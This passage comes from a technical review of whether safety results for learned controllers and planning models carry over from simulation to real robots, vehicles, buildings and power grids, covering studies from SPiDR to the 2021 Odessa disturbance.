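where v is the variance of the predictions, added up over the components of the state, and λ is the weight of the penalty. If all the versions predict a voltage of 1.04, the penalty is zero. If half of them predict 1.03 and half 1.05, the variance is 0.0001. With λ = 5,000, the step then costs an extra 0.5, half as much as a step in violation. The budget has to cover the penalties too, so the controller learns to avoid situations where the versions disagree.

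The justification is a bound on the real cost:

C_real ≤ C_sim + γL/(1 − γ) · D

D is the average one-step gap between the simulated and real systems along the controller's simulated runs. L limits how much the expected future cost can change per unit change in the state, and γ is the discount factor. Suppose γ is 0.99 and a voltage change of 0.01 per unit changes the expected future cost by at most 0.5, so L is 50. An average gap of 0.002 can add 9.9 to the cost. If the penalty is at least as large as the true gap term in every state, a controller that meets the budget in the penalised simulation also meets it in reality.

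Nobody can calculate the true gap from simulations alone, so SPiDR uses the disagreement between simulated versions as a substitute. The proof that this works assumes that the real system and each simulated version belong to an uncertainty set, meaning that each behaves almost like the average over all the versions. The proof measures closeness by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is infinite if the real system can do something that none of the versions can. For example, the guarantee doesn't apply if a real inverter can disconnect and none of the simulated ones can.

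The proof also assumes a finite number of states, and its bound grows with that number. A car's position and speed vary continuously, so the theorem does not strictly cover the robots in the experiments. Even where it applies, choosing a sufficient λ requires knowing how much the real system differs from the simulated ones. The proof supports penalising disagreement, but it does not guarantee that a particular robot is safe.

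### A race car and a four-legged robot

As and colleagues trained controllers entirely in simulation and tested them on two robots. A remote-controlled race car had to reach a target. It incurred a cost equal to its kinetic energy whenever it was inside an obstacle's area, plus 1 for each step outside the arena. A Unitree Go1, a four-legged robot, had to follow speed commands and incurred a cost of 1 for each step on which any joint went beyond 75% of its limit. For each method, the team trained five controllers from different random seeds, then tested each one in five trials on the car or ten on the Go1.

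On both robots, SPiDR's average cost stayed within the budget, while ordinary domain randomisation greatly exceeded it despite meeting it in simulation. The paper plots these costs without listing their values, so the clearest figures are for falls. The Go1 completed all of its trials without falling under SPiDR, but under RAMU, an earlier method for learning cautious controllers, it followed the commands in 12 ± 4.8% of trials and fell in the rest.

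This comparison is weak evidence about which form of caution is better. RAMU trained on a single version of the simulator, and As and colleagues think the lack of randomisation is the main reason it failed. Staying upright also differs from obeying the constraint, since the budget allows some steps beyond the joint limit. By the zero-failure rule, the 95% upper bound on one controller's fall rate after ten trials without a fall is 26%. Pooling 50 trials of five controllers would lower the bound to about 6%.

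Tests on the real robots also helped set the penalty weight, λ. The recommended procedure is to start with a large λ, test the controller on the real system, and reduce λ until the real cost is close to the budget. Only the first test relies on simulation alone, and it is safe only if the designers guessed a large enough λ. Later tests use real measurements to remove the spare margin, which brings the controller back to the edge of the constraint. On a grid, this tuning would mean accepting real voltage violations up to the allowance.

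A simpler way to add caution is to train with a smaller budget. On the car, training budgets of 7.5 and 0 reduced the real cost, but not enough. With a budget of 0, the algorithm failed to find a controller that met that limit even in simulation. A smaller budget also adds the same caution everywhere, including in states where the simulator is accurate.

In the simulated race-car task with the missing tyre forces, SPiDR was the only method that stayed within the budget. None of its training versions included tyre forces, so differences between their predictions could not directly reflect those forces. But the predictions probably differed most when the car drove fast, which is also when tyre forces matter most. Because SPiDR's penalty depends on these differences, it would not cover a missing effect that appears only where the predictions match.

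### Constraints in simulated grid operation

Grid controllers can fail to learn a constraint even in the simulator where they are trained. *RL2Grid* (Marchesini, Donnot and colleagues, 2025) presents a benchmark, built with grid operators, in which a controller has to run a transmission grid for a month in five-minute steps. In most tasks, the controller does this by changing how lines and equipment connect at substations. One constraint forbids leaving demand unmet or splitting the grid into islands. Another limits the total number of line overloads and resulting disconnections.

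On the smallest grid, with 14 substations, a standard learning algorithm called PPO kept the grid running for 74% of the month on average. A version of PPO trained with the constraints struggled to run the same grid and often exceeded the constraint thresholds. Its overloads were more severe than those of controllers trained without constraints, so it had no safety result in simulation that could carry over to a real grid. Marchesini and colleagues suspect that the constraints made the whole task harder to learn.

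A test can also be too easy. On the simulated distribution grid in *PowerZooJax* (2026), every learned controller had zero or almost zero voltage violations under normal conditions, but so did the grid with no control at all. The controllers differed only when the test narrowed the permitted band to between 0.96 and 1.04 per unit, without retraining them:

| Controller | Steps in violation per run | Reduction |
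|---|---|---|
| None | 8.73 | – |
| Learned with a constraint | 7.94 | 9% |
| Conventional voltage droop | 5.97 | 32% |
| Learned without a constraint | 4.91 | 44% |

The constraint probably had little effect because the simulated voltage rarely came near the original limits. A controller cannot learn to stay within a limit that no training run reaches. Zero violations is an informative result only if the same test produces violations with a worse controller or no controller.

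### From one grid simulator to another

Mukherjee, Hossain and colleagues trained controllers to protect three connected microgrids from a cyberattack (*Resilient Control of Networked Microgrids using Vertical Federated Reinforcement Learning*, 2023). The attacker falsifies the voltage settings of the grid-forming inverters, and a learned controller in each microgrid adds a correction. They trained the controllers on seven attack scenarios in a co-simulation and tested them on 300 in the same co-simulation. Most tests ended in a good recovery, but some had poorer results.

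The team then moved the controllers to Hypersim, a real-time simulator. The training simulator represented voltages by their slowly changing size and phase, while Hypersim computed the waveforms every 50 microseconds. When an attack lowered the settings of all three inverters at once, the voltages stayed bounded with the learned controllers, but the microgrids lost stability without them.

This tests whether the simpler model left out fast behaviour that would disrupt the controllers, and whether they still work when they exchange data with a grid model running in real time. It can't show whether the parameters were wrong, because the team made the generator and inverter models identical on both platforms. Mukherjee and colleagues call the set-up hardware-in-the-loop, but the grid, inverters and loads were all simulated, and the learned controllers ran as a Python program.

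The controllers' reward fell as the voltage moved away from its pre-attack value, so they did not learn a voltage limit either. The team left safe reinforcement learning to future work. The results show that the controllers can help the microgrids recover, but not that the voltage always stays within a permitted band.

A different study that used Hypersim found a very large gap. Ma, Ghamizi and colleagues (2025), in *SafePowerGraph-HIL*, trained a neural network to estimate the state of a nine-bus grid. The network is not a controller, but a controller that relied on its estimates would act on its errors. Training penalised estimates that broke the grid's operating limits. The team then tested the network on data from the real-time simulator and retrained it on some of that data:

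| Squared error in | Original simulator | Hypersim | Hypersim, after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bus voltages and angles | 0.00062 | 2.058 | 1.789 |
| Power at the reference bus | 0.00029 | 0.043 | 0.011 |

The error for the buses rose by a factor of about 3,300, and retraining removed only 13% of it. Both simulators represented a small grid in a steady state, so fast dynamics probably don't explain the increase. The cause could simply be different parameters or a different reference for the angles. Ma and colleagues attribute the increase to a shift between synthetic and realistic data but do not isolate the cause. Their "realistic" data also came from a simulated grid, so the error on a physical grid is still unknown.

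### An engine controller meets real valves

*Transfer of Reinforcement Learning-Based Controllers from Model- to Hardware-in-the-Loop* (Picerno, Koch and colleagues, 2023) describes moving a learned controller from simulation to a bench with real automotive parts. The controller operates a valve that returns some of a diesel engine's exhaust to its intake. More recirculation generally lowers emissions of nitrogen oxides (NOx) but raises soot, so the controller has to balance the two.

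The bench had a real engine control unit, turbocharger, throttle valves and fuel injectors. The engine itself was still simulated, with the same model as in training. Emissions relative to a conventional reference controller were as follows:

| Stage | NOx | Soot |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation, best controller | −7.7% | −26.5% |
| Bench, without retraining | −23% | +30% |
| Bench, after 32 hours of retraining | −0.1% | −5.8% |

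Since the engine model was the same, the engine's physics cannot explain the increase in soot. Picerno and colleagues point to delays, imperfect valve movement and differences between the real control unit and its simplified simulated version. The reference also changed from a model of the production controller to the controller itself, which may account for part of the difference.

Further training on the bench with the original reward did not restore the balance, so the team had to change the weight of NOx in the reward and retrain. Simulation was still useful, because training from scratch on the bench took 189 hours. But the remaining improvement on the bench was much smaller than in simulation, and it could change again on a real engine.

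### Trials in real buildings

None of these grid studies tested a controller on a live grid. No detailed public report seems to compare a learned voltage controller's violations on a live grid with those in simulation. Utilities may have run such trials without publishing them.

Heating and cooling provide more field evidence, though still not much. Mulayim, Pergantis and colleagues (2025), in *Comparative Field Deployment of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Model Predictive Control*, found four earlier peer-reviewed trials of reinforcement learning in residential buildings, with a total of 43 days of testing. They added a month in an occupied house in Indiana:

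| Trial | Days | Where the controller learned | Reported result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leuven, 2016 | 3 | In the building | Lower peaks in solar power sent to the grid |
| Knoxville, 2020 | 5 | Simulator | 11–21% lower cost |
| Dübendorf, 2022 | 5 | Simulator | 27% less energy |
| Dübendorf, 2025 | 30 | Simulator | 26–32% less energy, with comfort maintained |
| West Lafayette | 30 | Records from the house | 20.9% less energy, three reports of discomfort |

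The three controllers trained in simulators account for 40 of these days. Their main results are savings, which do not show how often the temperature left its permitted range or whether the simulator had predicted those departures. The Knoxville saving is relative to a simulated baseline, so it also depends on a model.

In the Indiana house, Mulayim and colleagues also tested model predictive control, which uses a model of the house to plan ahead, for a month. It saved 18.1%, and the uncertainty ranges for its savings and the learned controller's overlap almost completely. The learned controller kept the house cooler, especially while it was adapting at the start. The occupants complained once during that phase and twice around the middle of the month. Because the learned controller used no simulator, these complaints are evidence about the risks of learning during deployment rather than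 about transfer from simulation.

Mulayim and colleagues also cite a comparison of advanced controllers in a commercial building, where failures often came from communication errors between programs rather than from the control algorithms. A simulator that delivers every message would not reveal these errors.

*Reinforcement Learning in High-Energy Physics* (Anzalone, 2026) reports that learned controllers already run on real particle accelerators, but lists safety and transfer from simulation among the open problems. A controller's success in a building is weak evidence that one would succeed on a power grid, because an inverter can trip in a fraction of a second, while a house takes hours to become uncomfortable and its occupants can complain or change the thermostat.

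### What the conventional safeguards contributed

Many of these learned controllers worked within limits that engineers had written. On RL2Grid's 14-substation grid, one simple rule called the learned controller only when a line exceeded 95% of its capacity, and otherwise did nothing. With the rule, PPO's average survival rose from 74% of the month to 99%. For DQN, another learning algorithm, it rose from 7% to 86%, so most of that controller's success depended on the rule. On a 36-substation grid with unexpected line failures, the best result with any rule was 29% of the month, or about nine days.

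The microgrid controllers had limits on the settings they could send and filters on their actions. In the Indiana house, the learned controller could change only the thermostat's target, and the thermostat still operated the heat pump. These trials therefore don't show what would have happened if the learned controllers had operated the equipment directly. SPiDR's robots are the clearest success for learned behaviour because the paper describes no separate safety filter. However, the team used real trials to choose the penalty weight.

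The engine study used both kinds of protection. Too much recirculated exhaust can stall an engine as the car pulls away, so the engineers capped the valve's opening during those moments. On the bench, the retrained controller kept to the target speed while pulling away. Soot was limited only by a term in the reward, and it rose by 30% when the controller first moved to the bench. The argument that the engine won't stall can rest mainly on the cap, whatever the controller has learned, but the argument that soot will stay low depends on the learned behaviour carrying over from simulation.

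*SAVER* (2021) applies the same idea to grid voltage. It adds a separate safety layer to the learned controller because penalties during training do not always guarantee safety in use. This layer has to predict how each action will affect the voltage, whereas a cap on a valve can work without predicting the engine's response. If those predictions rely on the simulator used to train the controller, the same error can affect both the controller and the safety layer.

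## The same tests run in simulation and on physical vehicles and drones

The most direct way to find out whether a safety result transfers is to run the same test case in simulation and on the physical system and check the same safety property both times. Researchers have done this mainly with cars, drones and robots, because they can repeat a test on a closed track with a dummy pedestrian but can't repeatedly short-circuit a live transmission line to see how much the result varies.

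A paired test has four possible outcomes:

| | Passes on the physical system | Fails on the physical system |
|---|---|---|
| Passes in simulation | Agreement | Missed failure |
| Fails in simulation | False alarm | Agreement |

A false alarm sends engineers looking for a fault that the real system does not have. A missed failure is a safety risk, because engineers may deploy the controller based on the simulation results. An overall agreement rate does not distinguish between these errors. If 5% of tests fail on the physical system and every test passes in simulation, the results agree 95% of the time, but the simulation misses every failure. Equal failure rates can also mislead, because different tests may fail in each environment. If 10 of 100 tests fail in each, they may be the same ten tests or twenty different ones.

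*Toward Generating Sufficiently Valid Test Case Results* (Steimle, Weber and Maurer, 2021) reports that experts in the car industry still commonly check a simulation by visually comparing its graphs with graphs of measured data, and that this usually gives no objective evidence that the results are valid enough for a safety decision.

### A car and a hesitating pedestrian

In *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, Fremont, Kim and colleagues (2020) ran the same tests in simulation and with a full-size car, a Lincoln MKZ that used the open-source driving software Apollo. They built a detailed simulated copy of a test site in Concord, California. In each test, the car turned right at an intersection while a pedestrian started to cross, hesitated in the road and then walked on. The tests differed in when the pedestrian set off, how far they walked before hesitating and how long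 they hesitated. The safety property required the centres of the car and the pedestrian to stay more than 2.5 metres apart. Since the front bumper is 2.1 metres from the car's centre, this leaves about 40 centimetres in front of the car.

About 2% of the 1,294 simulated cases violated the property. The team chose seven cases for the track, where eight people needed half a day to set up the equipment and another half day for about 25 runs. They reported 23 runs, with a pedestrian dummy on a moving platform:

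| Result in simulation | Cases | Track runs | Violations on the track |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failed | 2 | 8 | 5, including a collision |
| Passed, but similar cases failed | 3 | 10 | 1 |
| Passed, and similar cases passed | 2 | 5 | 0 |

On the track, 5 of 8 runs of the unsafe cases were unsafe (63%), and 14 of 15 runs of the safe cases were safe (93%). The 95% intervals are wide, about 24 to 91% and 68 to 99.8%. They should be even wider, because they are calculated as if all runs were independent, but repeated runs of the same case share the same pedestrian timing.

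These figures do not show what share of real failures the simulation would catch, because the team deliberately oversampled failing cases. If all 1,294 cases behaved on the track like the chosen ones, the 2% that failed in simulation would produce violations in about 1.25% of all cases. The other 98% would produce violations in one run out of 15, or about 6.5% of all cases. The simulation would then have flagged only one in six real violations. The true share is probably higher, since most of the 15 runs came from cases close to failing ones. To measure it, engineers would have to test a random sample of simulated passes on the track.

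### Margins and repeated runs

In the simulation of M3, one of the three borderline cases, the car stayed 5.85 metres from the pedestrian, a margin of 3.35 metres above the required minimum. Two of the three track runs had similar margins, of 3.86 and 3.23 metres. In the other run, the car came within 1.94 metres of the pedestrian, 0.56 metres less than the minimum.

M3 had a larger simulated margin than S1, one of the two cases the team considered clearly safe. The team called M3 borderline because cases with slightly different timing failed, and those failures were a better warning than the margin. In the bad run, Apollo alternated between yielding to the pedestrian and trying to pass first. When software switches between two decisions like this, a slight change in timing can change the distance by metres, so the margin from a single simulated run is weak evidence of safety.

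The closest distance also varied widely across five track runs of another borderline case, from 3.4 to 14.4 metres. Some of this variation came from the test equipment, which required a person to start the dummy by hand when a countdown ended. The team therefore simulated four recorded track runs five more times each, using the actual timing from each run.

The team compared the car's paths using the Skorokhod metric, which allows for shifts in timing and here counts one metre or one second as one unit. The track and simulated paths were 5.1 to 10.9 units apart on average. The five simulations of the same run were 1.1 to 3.7 units apart, even though the simulator was deterministic. The variation came from Apollo or its connection to the simulator, so a case that passed once in simulation might have failed if the team had run it again.

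Fremont and colleagues concluded that the simulator was not yet accurate enough to support guarantees about the real car. With a distance of 5 units between the simulated and real paths, the simulated car would have to stay at least 7.5 metres from the pedestrian to guarantee a real distance of 2.5 metres, which it did in none of the seven chosen cases. Averaged over the whole path, the difference was only 0.9 to 1.4 units, but a collision depends on the car's position at one moment.

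### A small car with degraded camera images

In *Mind the Gap!*, Stocco, Pulfer and Tonella (2021) ran many more pairs of tests by using a one-sixteenth-scale car on an 11-metre track. Three types of neural network steered the car from camera images. During each lap, the team degraded the images with one of 19 effects, such as blur, fog or a change in brightness, at one of five strengths. This gave 285 pairs of tests. The car failed a test if it left the track.

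Of 285 laps, the car completed 88 without a failure in simulation and 79 on the physical track. The totals were similar because errors in opposite directions partly cancelled. One network passed 7 of 15 tests with changed brightness and contrast in simulation but only 1 of 15 on the physical car, while another network passed more tests overall on the physical car than in simulation. The team also examined 86 tests that the car had passed in simulation. It failed 25 of them on the physical track, and in 21 of those failures it could not get back onto the track.

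The team also ran 36 adversarial tests, adding a pattern to the camera image to make the network steer the wrong way. The physical result was milder than the simulated one in 16 tests, equally severe in 20 and never worse. Stocco and colleagues suggest that engineers can run this kind of test in simulation alone. The evidence for this is weaker than the counts imply, because one network had the worst possible score in all 12 of its simulated tests, so its physical results could not have been worse. Even if the other 24 tests were independent, the 95% upper bound on the rate of worse physical results would be about 12%.

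Another experiment tested a way to find failures that simulation had missed without repeating every test on the physical car. To estimate a network's uncertainty, the team randomly switched off parts of it and measured how much its steering output changed. If engineers repeated only the simulated passes with above-median uncertainty, they would run 42 of the 86 tests and find 21 of the 25 failures. The other four are 16% of the failures, though the paper reports them as 5%, their share of all 86 tests. In all four, the car left the track without recovering.

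The simulator may not have caused every disagreement. The team trained one set of networks on simulated images and another on real ones, so the controllers differed as well as the environments. They also ran each test only once per environment. Given how much repeated runs varied in the pedestrian study, some disagreements may be due to chance. Repeating some tests on the physical car would show how often its results differ between runs of the same test.

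### Two simulators, one test

*Digital Twins Are Not Monozygotic* (Borg, Ben Abdessalem and colleagues, 2020) compared two commercial car simulators, PreScan and Pro-SiVIC, by testing a system that warns drivers about pedestrians. The simulated scene was a straight road with one pedestrian and almost nothing else. In each simulator, a search algorithm varied the speeds and the pedestrian's path to find 400 dangerous situations. A test counted as a safety violation if the system did not detect the pedestrian and the car hit or nearly hit them.

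The totals were almost the same, with 229 violations in PreScan and 236 in Pro-SiVIC. The team then ran each simulator's tests in the other one:

| Result in the first simulator | Tests | Violations in the other simulator |
|---|---|---|
| Violation in PreScan | 229 | 78 (34%) |
| No violation in PreScan | 171 | 38 (22%) |
| Violation in Pro-SiVIC | 236 | 212 (90%) |
| No violation in Pro-SiVIC | 164 | 0 |

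Most disagreements arose from differences in how the simulators moved the car and the pedestrian, not from pedestrian detection. In 106 of the 151 PreScan violations that disappeared in Pro-SiVIC, the car and the pedestrian no longer came dangerously close. Only a car speed above 72 km/h reliably predicted violations in both simulators.

Searching for failures in a simulator can exaggerate such differences, since the search also finds situations that are dangerous only because of that simulator's errors. Reinforcement learning has the opposite bias, favouring situations that look safe because of those errors.

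*Two is Better Than One* (Biagiola, Stocco and colleagues, 2023) used two simulators together and reported a failure only when both agreed. This predicted failures better than either simulator alone, but the failures were those of a digital twin of a small car, not the car itself. Requiring agreement removes false alarms but misses more real failures. If each simulator catches 80% of real failures and their errors are independent, both catch only 64%, while at least one catches 96%. For safety, engineers would do better to investigate a failure in either simulator. Errors that both simulators share, such as a missing delay, would still go unnoticed.

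### Replacing one part at a time

A paired test shows that two environments disagree but not why. Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco (2025), in *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems*, added two intermediate environments to find the cause. They drove a small car around obstacles in matched tests, with four combinations of real and simulated parts:

| Environment | Car's motion | Camera and distance sensor |
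|---|---|---|
| Simulation | Simulated | Simulated |
| Vehicle-in-the-loop | Real | Simulated |
| Mixed reality | Real | Real, with simulated obstacles added |
| Real test | Real | Real |

A motion-capture system tracked the car and kept its simulated position matched to its real one. A change in the result between the first and second environments probably comes from the model of the car's motion, and a change between the second and third probably comes from the simulated sensor data.

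The team found that sensor data contributed more than motion to the differences in driving behaviour. Real runs also varied more than purely simulated ones. Mixed reality came closest to the real tests and was the only one of the three artificial environments to reproduce real failures. However, its obstacles were still computer-generated, and a simulated pedestrian in a real image may not reveal that a car fails to detect real pedestrians because of their clothing or the light on them.

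### Drones

*Uncovering Failures in Cyber-Physical System State Transitions* (2026) describes a search for faults in search-and-rescue drone software. A program varied the timing of commands, the pilot's actions and conditions such as satellite interference in thousands of possible combinations, and found eight faults in simulation. In one, the drone ignored a pilot who tried to take manual control during take-off. The developers had found only one of the eight faults in 18 months, despite thousands of hours of their own simulations and hundreds of real flights.

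The researchers then tested six of the faults on a real six-rotor drone, and four occurred again. In one of these flights, the drone switched rapidly between two modes and nearly crashed before the pilot stepped in. The two that did not recur involved the geofence, a virtual boundary that the drone must not cross. The real drone carried out the pilot's command in both tests, but it often registered a breach of the boundary earlier than expected.

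This study could detect only false alarms, because the researchers flew only tests that had failed in simulation. They also left out one fault because reproducing it might have caused a crash. Physical tests are hardest to justify for the most dangerous failures, so paired studies will tend to have the least evidence about those failures.

In *FlightDiffusion* (2025), a drone flew nine manoeuvres 20 times each in simulation and in reality, succeeding in 62.8% of simulated runs and 61.7% of real ones. The paper calls these rates statistically equivalent because it found no significant difference between them. But with only 180 runs in each environment, the true difference could be as large as about 10 percentage points in either direction. The averages also don't show whether the same conditions caused the failures in both environments.

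These results don't clearly show that agreement between simulation and physical tests has improved since 2020. Tests on drones confirmed 4 of 6 simulated failures, about the same share as the 5 of 8 in the pedestrian study, but both samples are tiny. Neither drone study gives a rate of missed failures to compare with the 1 in 15 runs for the full-size car or the 25 in 86 tests for the small car.

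### Learned world models as simulators

Robotics researchers increasingly test controllers in a learned world model, a neural network that predicts the next camera images from the current ones and the robot's movements. The controller reacts to each set of generated images, and the model then generates the next. Researchers don't have to build the scene by hand, but the generated video isn't guaranteed to obey the laws of physics.

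*Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics Team, 2025) compares the simulator's predictions with more than 1,600 trials of a real two-armed robot. The simulator ranked eight versions of a controller accurately, although it predicted lower success rates than the real ones. The team also tested the best version with changed backgrounds, added distracting objects or unfamiliar objects. Under these changes, the predicted and real success rates had a correlation of 0.86.

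*GigaWorld-1* (2026) uses the correlation between predicted and real success rates as the main measure of a world model's quality. This correlation helps developers choose between controllers, but it does not show how safe any of them is. If three controllers fail in 1%, 2% and 5% of real runs and the model predicts 0.1%, 0.2% and 0.5%, the correlation is perfect even though every predicted failure rate is ten times too low.

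The Gemini team also used the model to look for unsafe behaviour. They edited hazards into images of real scenes and let the controller act in the generated video. In the video, the robot touched a person's hand when told to grab a red block quickly, and closed a laptop with scissors still on the keyboard when told to shut it. The team rebuilt these scenes with props and saw the same behaviour from the real robot. As in the drone study, this confirms some predicted failures but does not measure how many the model misses. The generated episodes lasted only eight seconds, and the model still had difficulty simulating small objects and physical contact.

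Generated videos can show success where the robot really failed, so missed failures are a particular concern. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) warns that an inaccurate prediction can make an unsafe action look acceptable. In the tests in *DreamTrue* (2026), a baseline world model often showed a robot completing a task after a failed grasp. A new training method reduced the average error in success rates from 12.9 to 7.1 percentage points, although this error was measured against a conventional simulator. In *World Models Dream of Success* (2026), a similar method raised the share of failures that a model detected from 53% to 70%, with false alarms in 10% of successful runs. If 50 of 1,000 runs failed, the improved model would still miss 15 of them and raise 95 false alarms. The runs used to measure these rates were also in the training data, so the model could do worse on new runs.

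*Physical AI* (2026), a survey, points out a second source of error. A person or another AI model has to judge whether the generated video shows a success, and may count a failure the world model predicted correctly as a success. The survey calls for checks against paired real outcomes.

The most detailed test of how world models represent failure is by Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *WorldFailBench*. They compared seven models with a conventional simulator on two-armed robot tasks, using five controllers. They also ran the simulator twice from the same starting scenes to see how closely it agreed with itself:

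| Correlation across controllers | Simulator, repeated | Best world model | Worst world model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 0.94 | 0.60 | −0.31 |
| Failure rate at each stage of the task | 0.90 | 0.10 | −0.12 |

The repeated runs rule out chance as the main explanation for the models' poor results. The model that best predicted success rates barely predicted the stage at which controllers failed (correlation 0.05). Engineers who relied on it could work on how a robot puts objects down when the real problem was picking them up.

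Zhang and colleagues also looked for small changes in a scene that sharply reduced a controller's success. When they turned a bottle from 60 to 80 degrees, one controller's success rate fell from 100% to 0%. Two of the seven world models predicted a fall of only 20 percentage points, one predicted no change, and four predicted an improvement. Across 60 such pairs of scenes, the models understated the size of the change in 95% of comparisons. This is a serious weakness for safety testing, because the controller would appear to tolerate conditions in which it always fails.

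Some robots also use a world model during operation, in a safety filter that rejects actions predicted to have dangerous outcomes. *When World Models Lie* (2026) proposes adjusting the filter when the model's predictions turn out to be wrong, but tests this only on a simulated car and a simulated robot arm.

In the physical part of *WorldFailBench*, a humanoid robot swept up rubbish and collected clothes, using four versions of its controller for each task and 50 runs per version. The two best world models misjudged how often each type of failure occurred by about 9 percentage points on average, and the worst by 24. Repeated runs in the conventional simulator differed by about 6 points on its own tasks, so the best models may have been nearly as accurate as random variation between runs allows. Results varied between tasks, and one model's correlation for the stage of failure was 0.47 for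 sweeping but 0.05 for collecting clothes. *WorldFailBench* did not repeat the scene-change tests on the humanoid, so it did not measure how often world models miss a sudden loss of reliability in a physical robot.

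## Grid disturbances compared with the models used to plan for them

Lightning, trees and failing equipment cause short circuits on transmission grids, and instruments record how the grid responds. Engineers can then compare the recording with a simulation of the same short circuit. These comparisons cover the whole system in actual use, unlike tests of a car on a closed track, but engineers cannot choose or repeat the short circuit.

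To simulate a fault, grid planners start with a base case, which sets the demand, the output of every power station and the flow on every line. They apply a short circuit at one point, remove the faulted line after the few cycles a circuit breaker needs to open, and calculate how voltage, frequency and power change over the following seconds. The grid passes if voltages recover, oscillations die out and no healthy power station disconnects. Operators use the results to limit how much power the main lines may carry. After a real fault, planners can compare the grid's response with the simulated one.

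After a disturbance, engineers usually rerun the simulation from the recorded starting conditions with the same faults and disconnections. This is easier than forecasting, because planners could not have known all those details in advance. If the simulated grid still behaves differently from the real one, unforeseen events cannot explain the difference, so the error is probably in how the model represents the grid.

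### The western outage of August 1996

On August 10, 1996, the western North American grid broke into four parts, and about 7.5 million customers lost power. A line carrying 1,300 megawatts had sagged close to a tree and flashed over. Its power shifted to other lines, some of which carried up to 115% of their rated load. About five minutes later, two more lines failed, and malfunctioning protection equipment began to disconnect 13 generators at the McNary hydroelectric station one after another. Power started to swing back and forth across the grid about every four seconds. The swings stayed the same size at first, then grew until the main lines between Oregon and California disconnected, 75 seconds after the trouble at McNary began.

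Kosterev, Taylor and Mittelstadt (1999), in *Model Validation for the August 10, 1996 WSCC System Outage*, simulated this sequence with the region's standard planning database. They took the starting power flows from recordings and imposed the generator disconnections, so the model did not have to predict either. The simulated swings still died out, unlike the real ones. The simulated frequency fell only 60% as far as the real frequency, and the simulated voltage did not decay as the real voltage had.

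*Model Validation Using Synchrophasor Data* (2015) includes a simulation of the conditions before the blackout, which Kosterev and colleagues ran after the outage. The paper presents the simulation as what planners had expected to happen, but it shows only what the planners' data would have predicted for this sequence of events.

The team needed five changes to reproduce the outage:

| In the standard model | On the real grid |
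|---|---|
| The direct-current line to southern California carried constant power | Its converters reached their limits as the voltage fell, and its power began to swing |
| No central control of generation | Central control raised output in places that loaded the weakened lines further |
| Large steam turbines responded at once to falling frequency | Such turbines can take minutes to respond |
| Several voltage controls along the lower Columbia River were missing | Those controls limited how much the power stations there supported the voltage |
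| The current drawn by customers did not depend on voltage | Much of the demand came from air conditioners and irrigation pumps |

With these changes, the simulation followed the recordings closely. The growth rates below come from converting the paper's damping figures:

| Stage | Recorded swings | Simulated swings |
|---|---|---|
| Start of the oscillation | 0.266 Hz, steady | 0.247 Hz, steady |
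| After central control raised output | 0.242 Hz, each 18% larger than the last | 0.237 Hz, each 18% larger |
| Just before the break-up | 0.217 Hz, each 62% larger | 0.208 Hz, each 49% larger |

This agreement is weaker evidence for the corrected model than it looks. After the first four changes, the simulated swings still died out faster than the real ones, so Kosterev and colleagues improved the match by increasing the share of motors in the model of customers' demand. A larger share was plausible for a Saturday in August, but the increase could also have compensated for an error elsewhere. To find out, engineers would have to simulate a different disturbance without adjusting the model again. Utilities in the region adopted the changes only on an interim basis, for studies of how much power the lines could carry.

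The planners had left out some of this behaviour because it normally matters little in the first seconds after a fault. Planning studies typically omitted central control of generation, for example. But the 1996 disturbance lasted more than a minute, long enough for slow controls to determine whether the swings grew or died out.

### Ten disturbances since 2016

Solar, wind and battery plants have since added a different kind of model error, because their software can cut their output within a fraction of a second. NERC (2025) counted ten large disturbances since 2016 in which many of these inverter-based resources unexpectedly reduced their output, by nearly 15,000 megawatts in total. About 10,000 megawatts of that was lost between 2020 and 2024. Many more such plants were running by then, so the increase does not show that individual plants had become less reliable.

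NERC regards poor models and poor study practices as contributing causes. Its May 2025 alert, *Essential Actions to Industry*, reports that planning processes had not predicted these events and that NERC's own studies could not replicate how the grid and the plants had behaved. NERC summarises those studies in one sentence and gives no results for individual events, so it is not clear how far the simulations were from the recordings. NERC already knew what had happened when it ran the studies, and in 1996 such knowledge had been enough to produce a close match.

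### One fault near Odessa, Texas

One of the best-documented of these events began at 11:21 a.m. on May 9, 2021. According to *Odessa Disturbance* (2021), by NERC and the regional grid reliability monitor Texas RE, a surge arrester failed at a gas-fired power station near Odessa, Texas, and caused a short circuit on one phase. A circuit breaker cleared the fault within three cycles (50 milliseconds). During the fault, the voltage fell to 0.72 per unit at the station's connection to the grid and to 0.54 per unit at one point on a lower-voltage line. It returned almost to normal within a couple of cycles after the breaker opened.

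The gas-fired station lost 192 megawatts as a direct result of the fault. Solar plants lost another 1,112 megawatts, about a quarter of all the solar power on the Texas grid at that moment, and wind plants lost 36. Some of the affected plants were 200 miles away. The solar and wind plants' own controls and protection had reduced their output, and the breaker had not cut off any of them.

Whether the simulated result held depends on the safety property. The grid as a whole stayed stable, as the planners' studies required, with frequency falling to about 59.8 hertz and no blackout. But many plants failed to ride through an ordinary fault that the protection had cleared correctly. Planners had not allowed for this loss of generation, which would grow in proportion if Texas added more solar plants with the same inverters.

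#### What the plants did

The largest share of the loss came from inverters that could no longer track the grid's phase angle. An inverter has to time its current to match the grid's voltage wave, and a fault can shift that wave abruptly. Inverters from one manufacturer shut down when the shift reached about 10 degrees, which is less than half a millisecond at 60 hertz. They waited five minutes before restarting. The manufacturer said other protective functions were sufficient. It had disabled this shutdown function in new inverters but removed it from existing plants only on request.

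Other inverters shut down because of very short voltage peaks above 1.3 per unit. At one plant, the inverters probably helped cause these peaks by injecting reactive current after the voltage had recovered. At a different plant, the feeders, which are the lines that collect power from groups of inverters, had relays that tripped at 1.2 per unit. The owner could not explain what those relays were protecting.

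One plant had older inverters that paused whenever the voltage fell below 0.9 per unit. They should have recovered quickly, but the plant's central controller slowed them by applying the limit on how fast output may rise in normal operation. Another plant lost 25 inverters because a relay measured a frequency of 57.5 hertz, although the grid's frequency never fell below 59.8 hertz. The relay calculated the frequency over three cycles, which included the distorted voltage during the fault. Its manufacturer recommended waiting at least five cycles before tripping, but the relay had no delay.

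#### What the models could show

ERCOT, the Texas grid operator, had studied similar faults, but its planning models had not shown the loss of solar power. Those studies came before the event, so Odessa is a more direct test of planning than the 1996 rerun.

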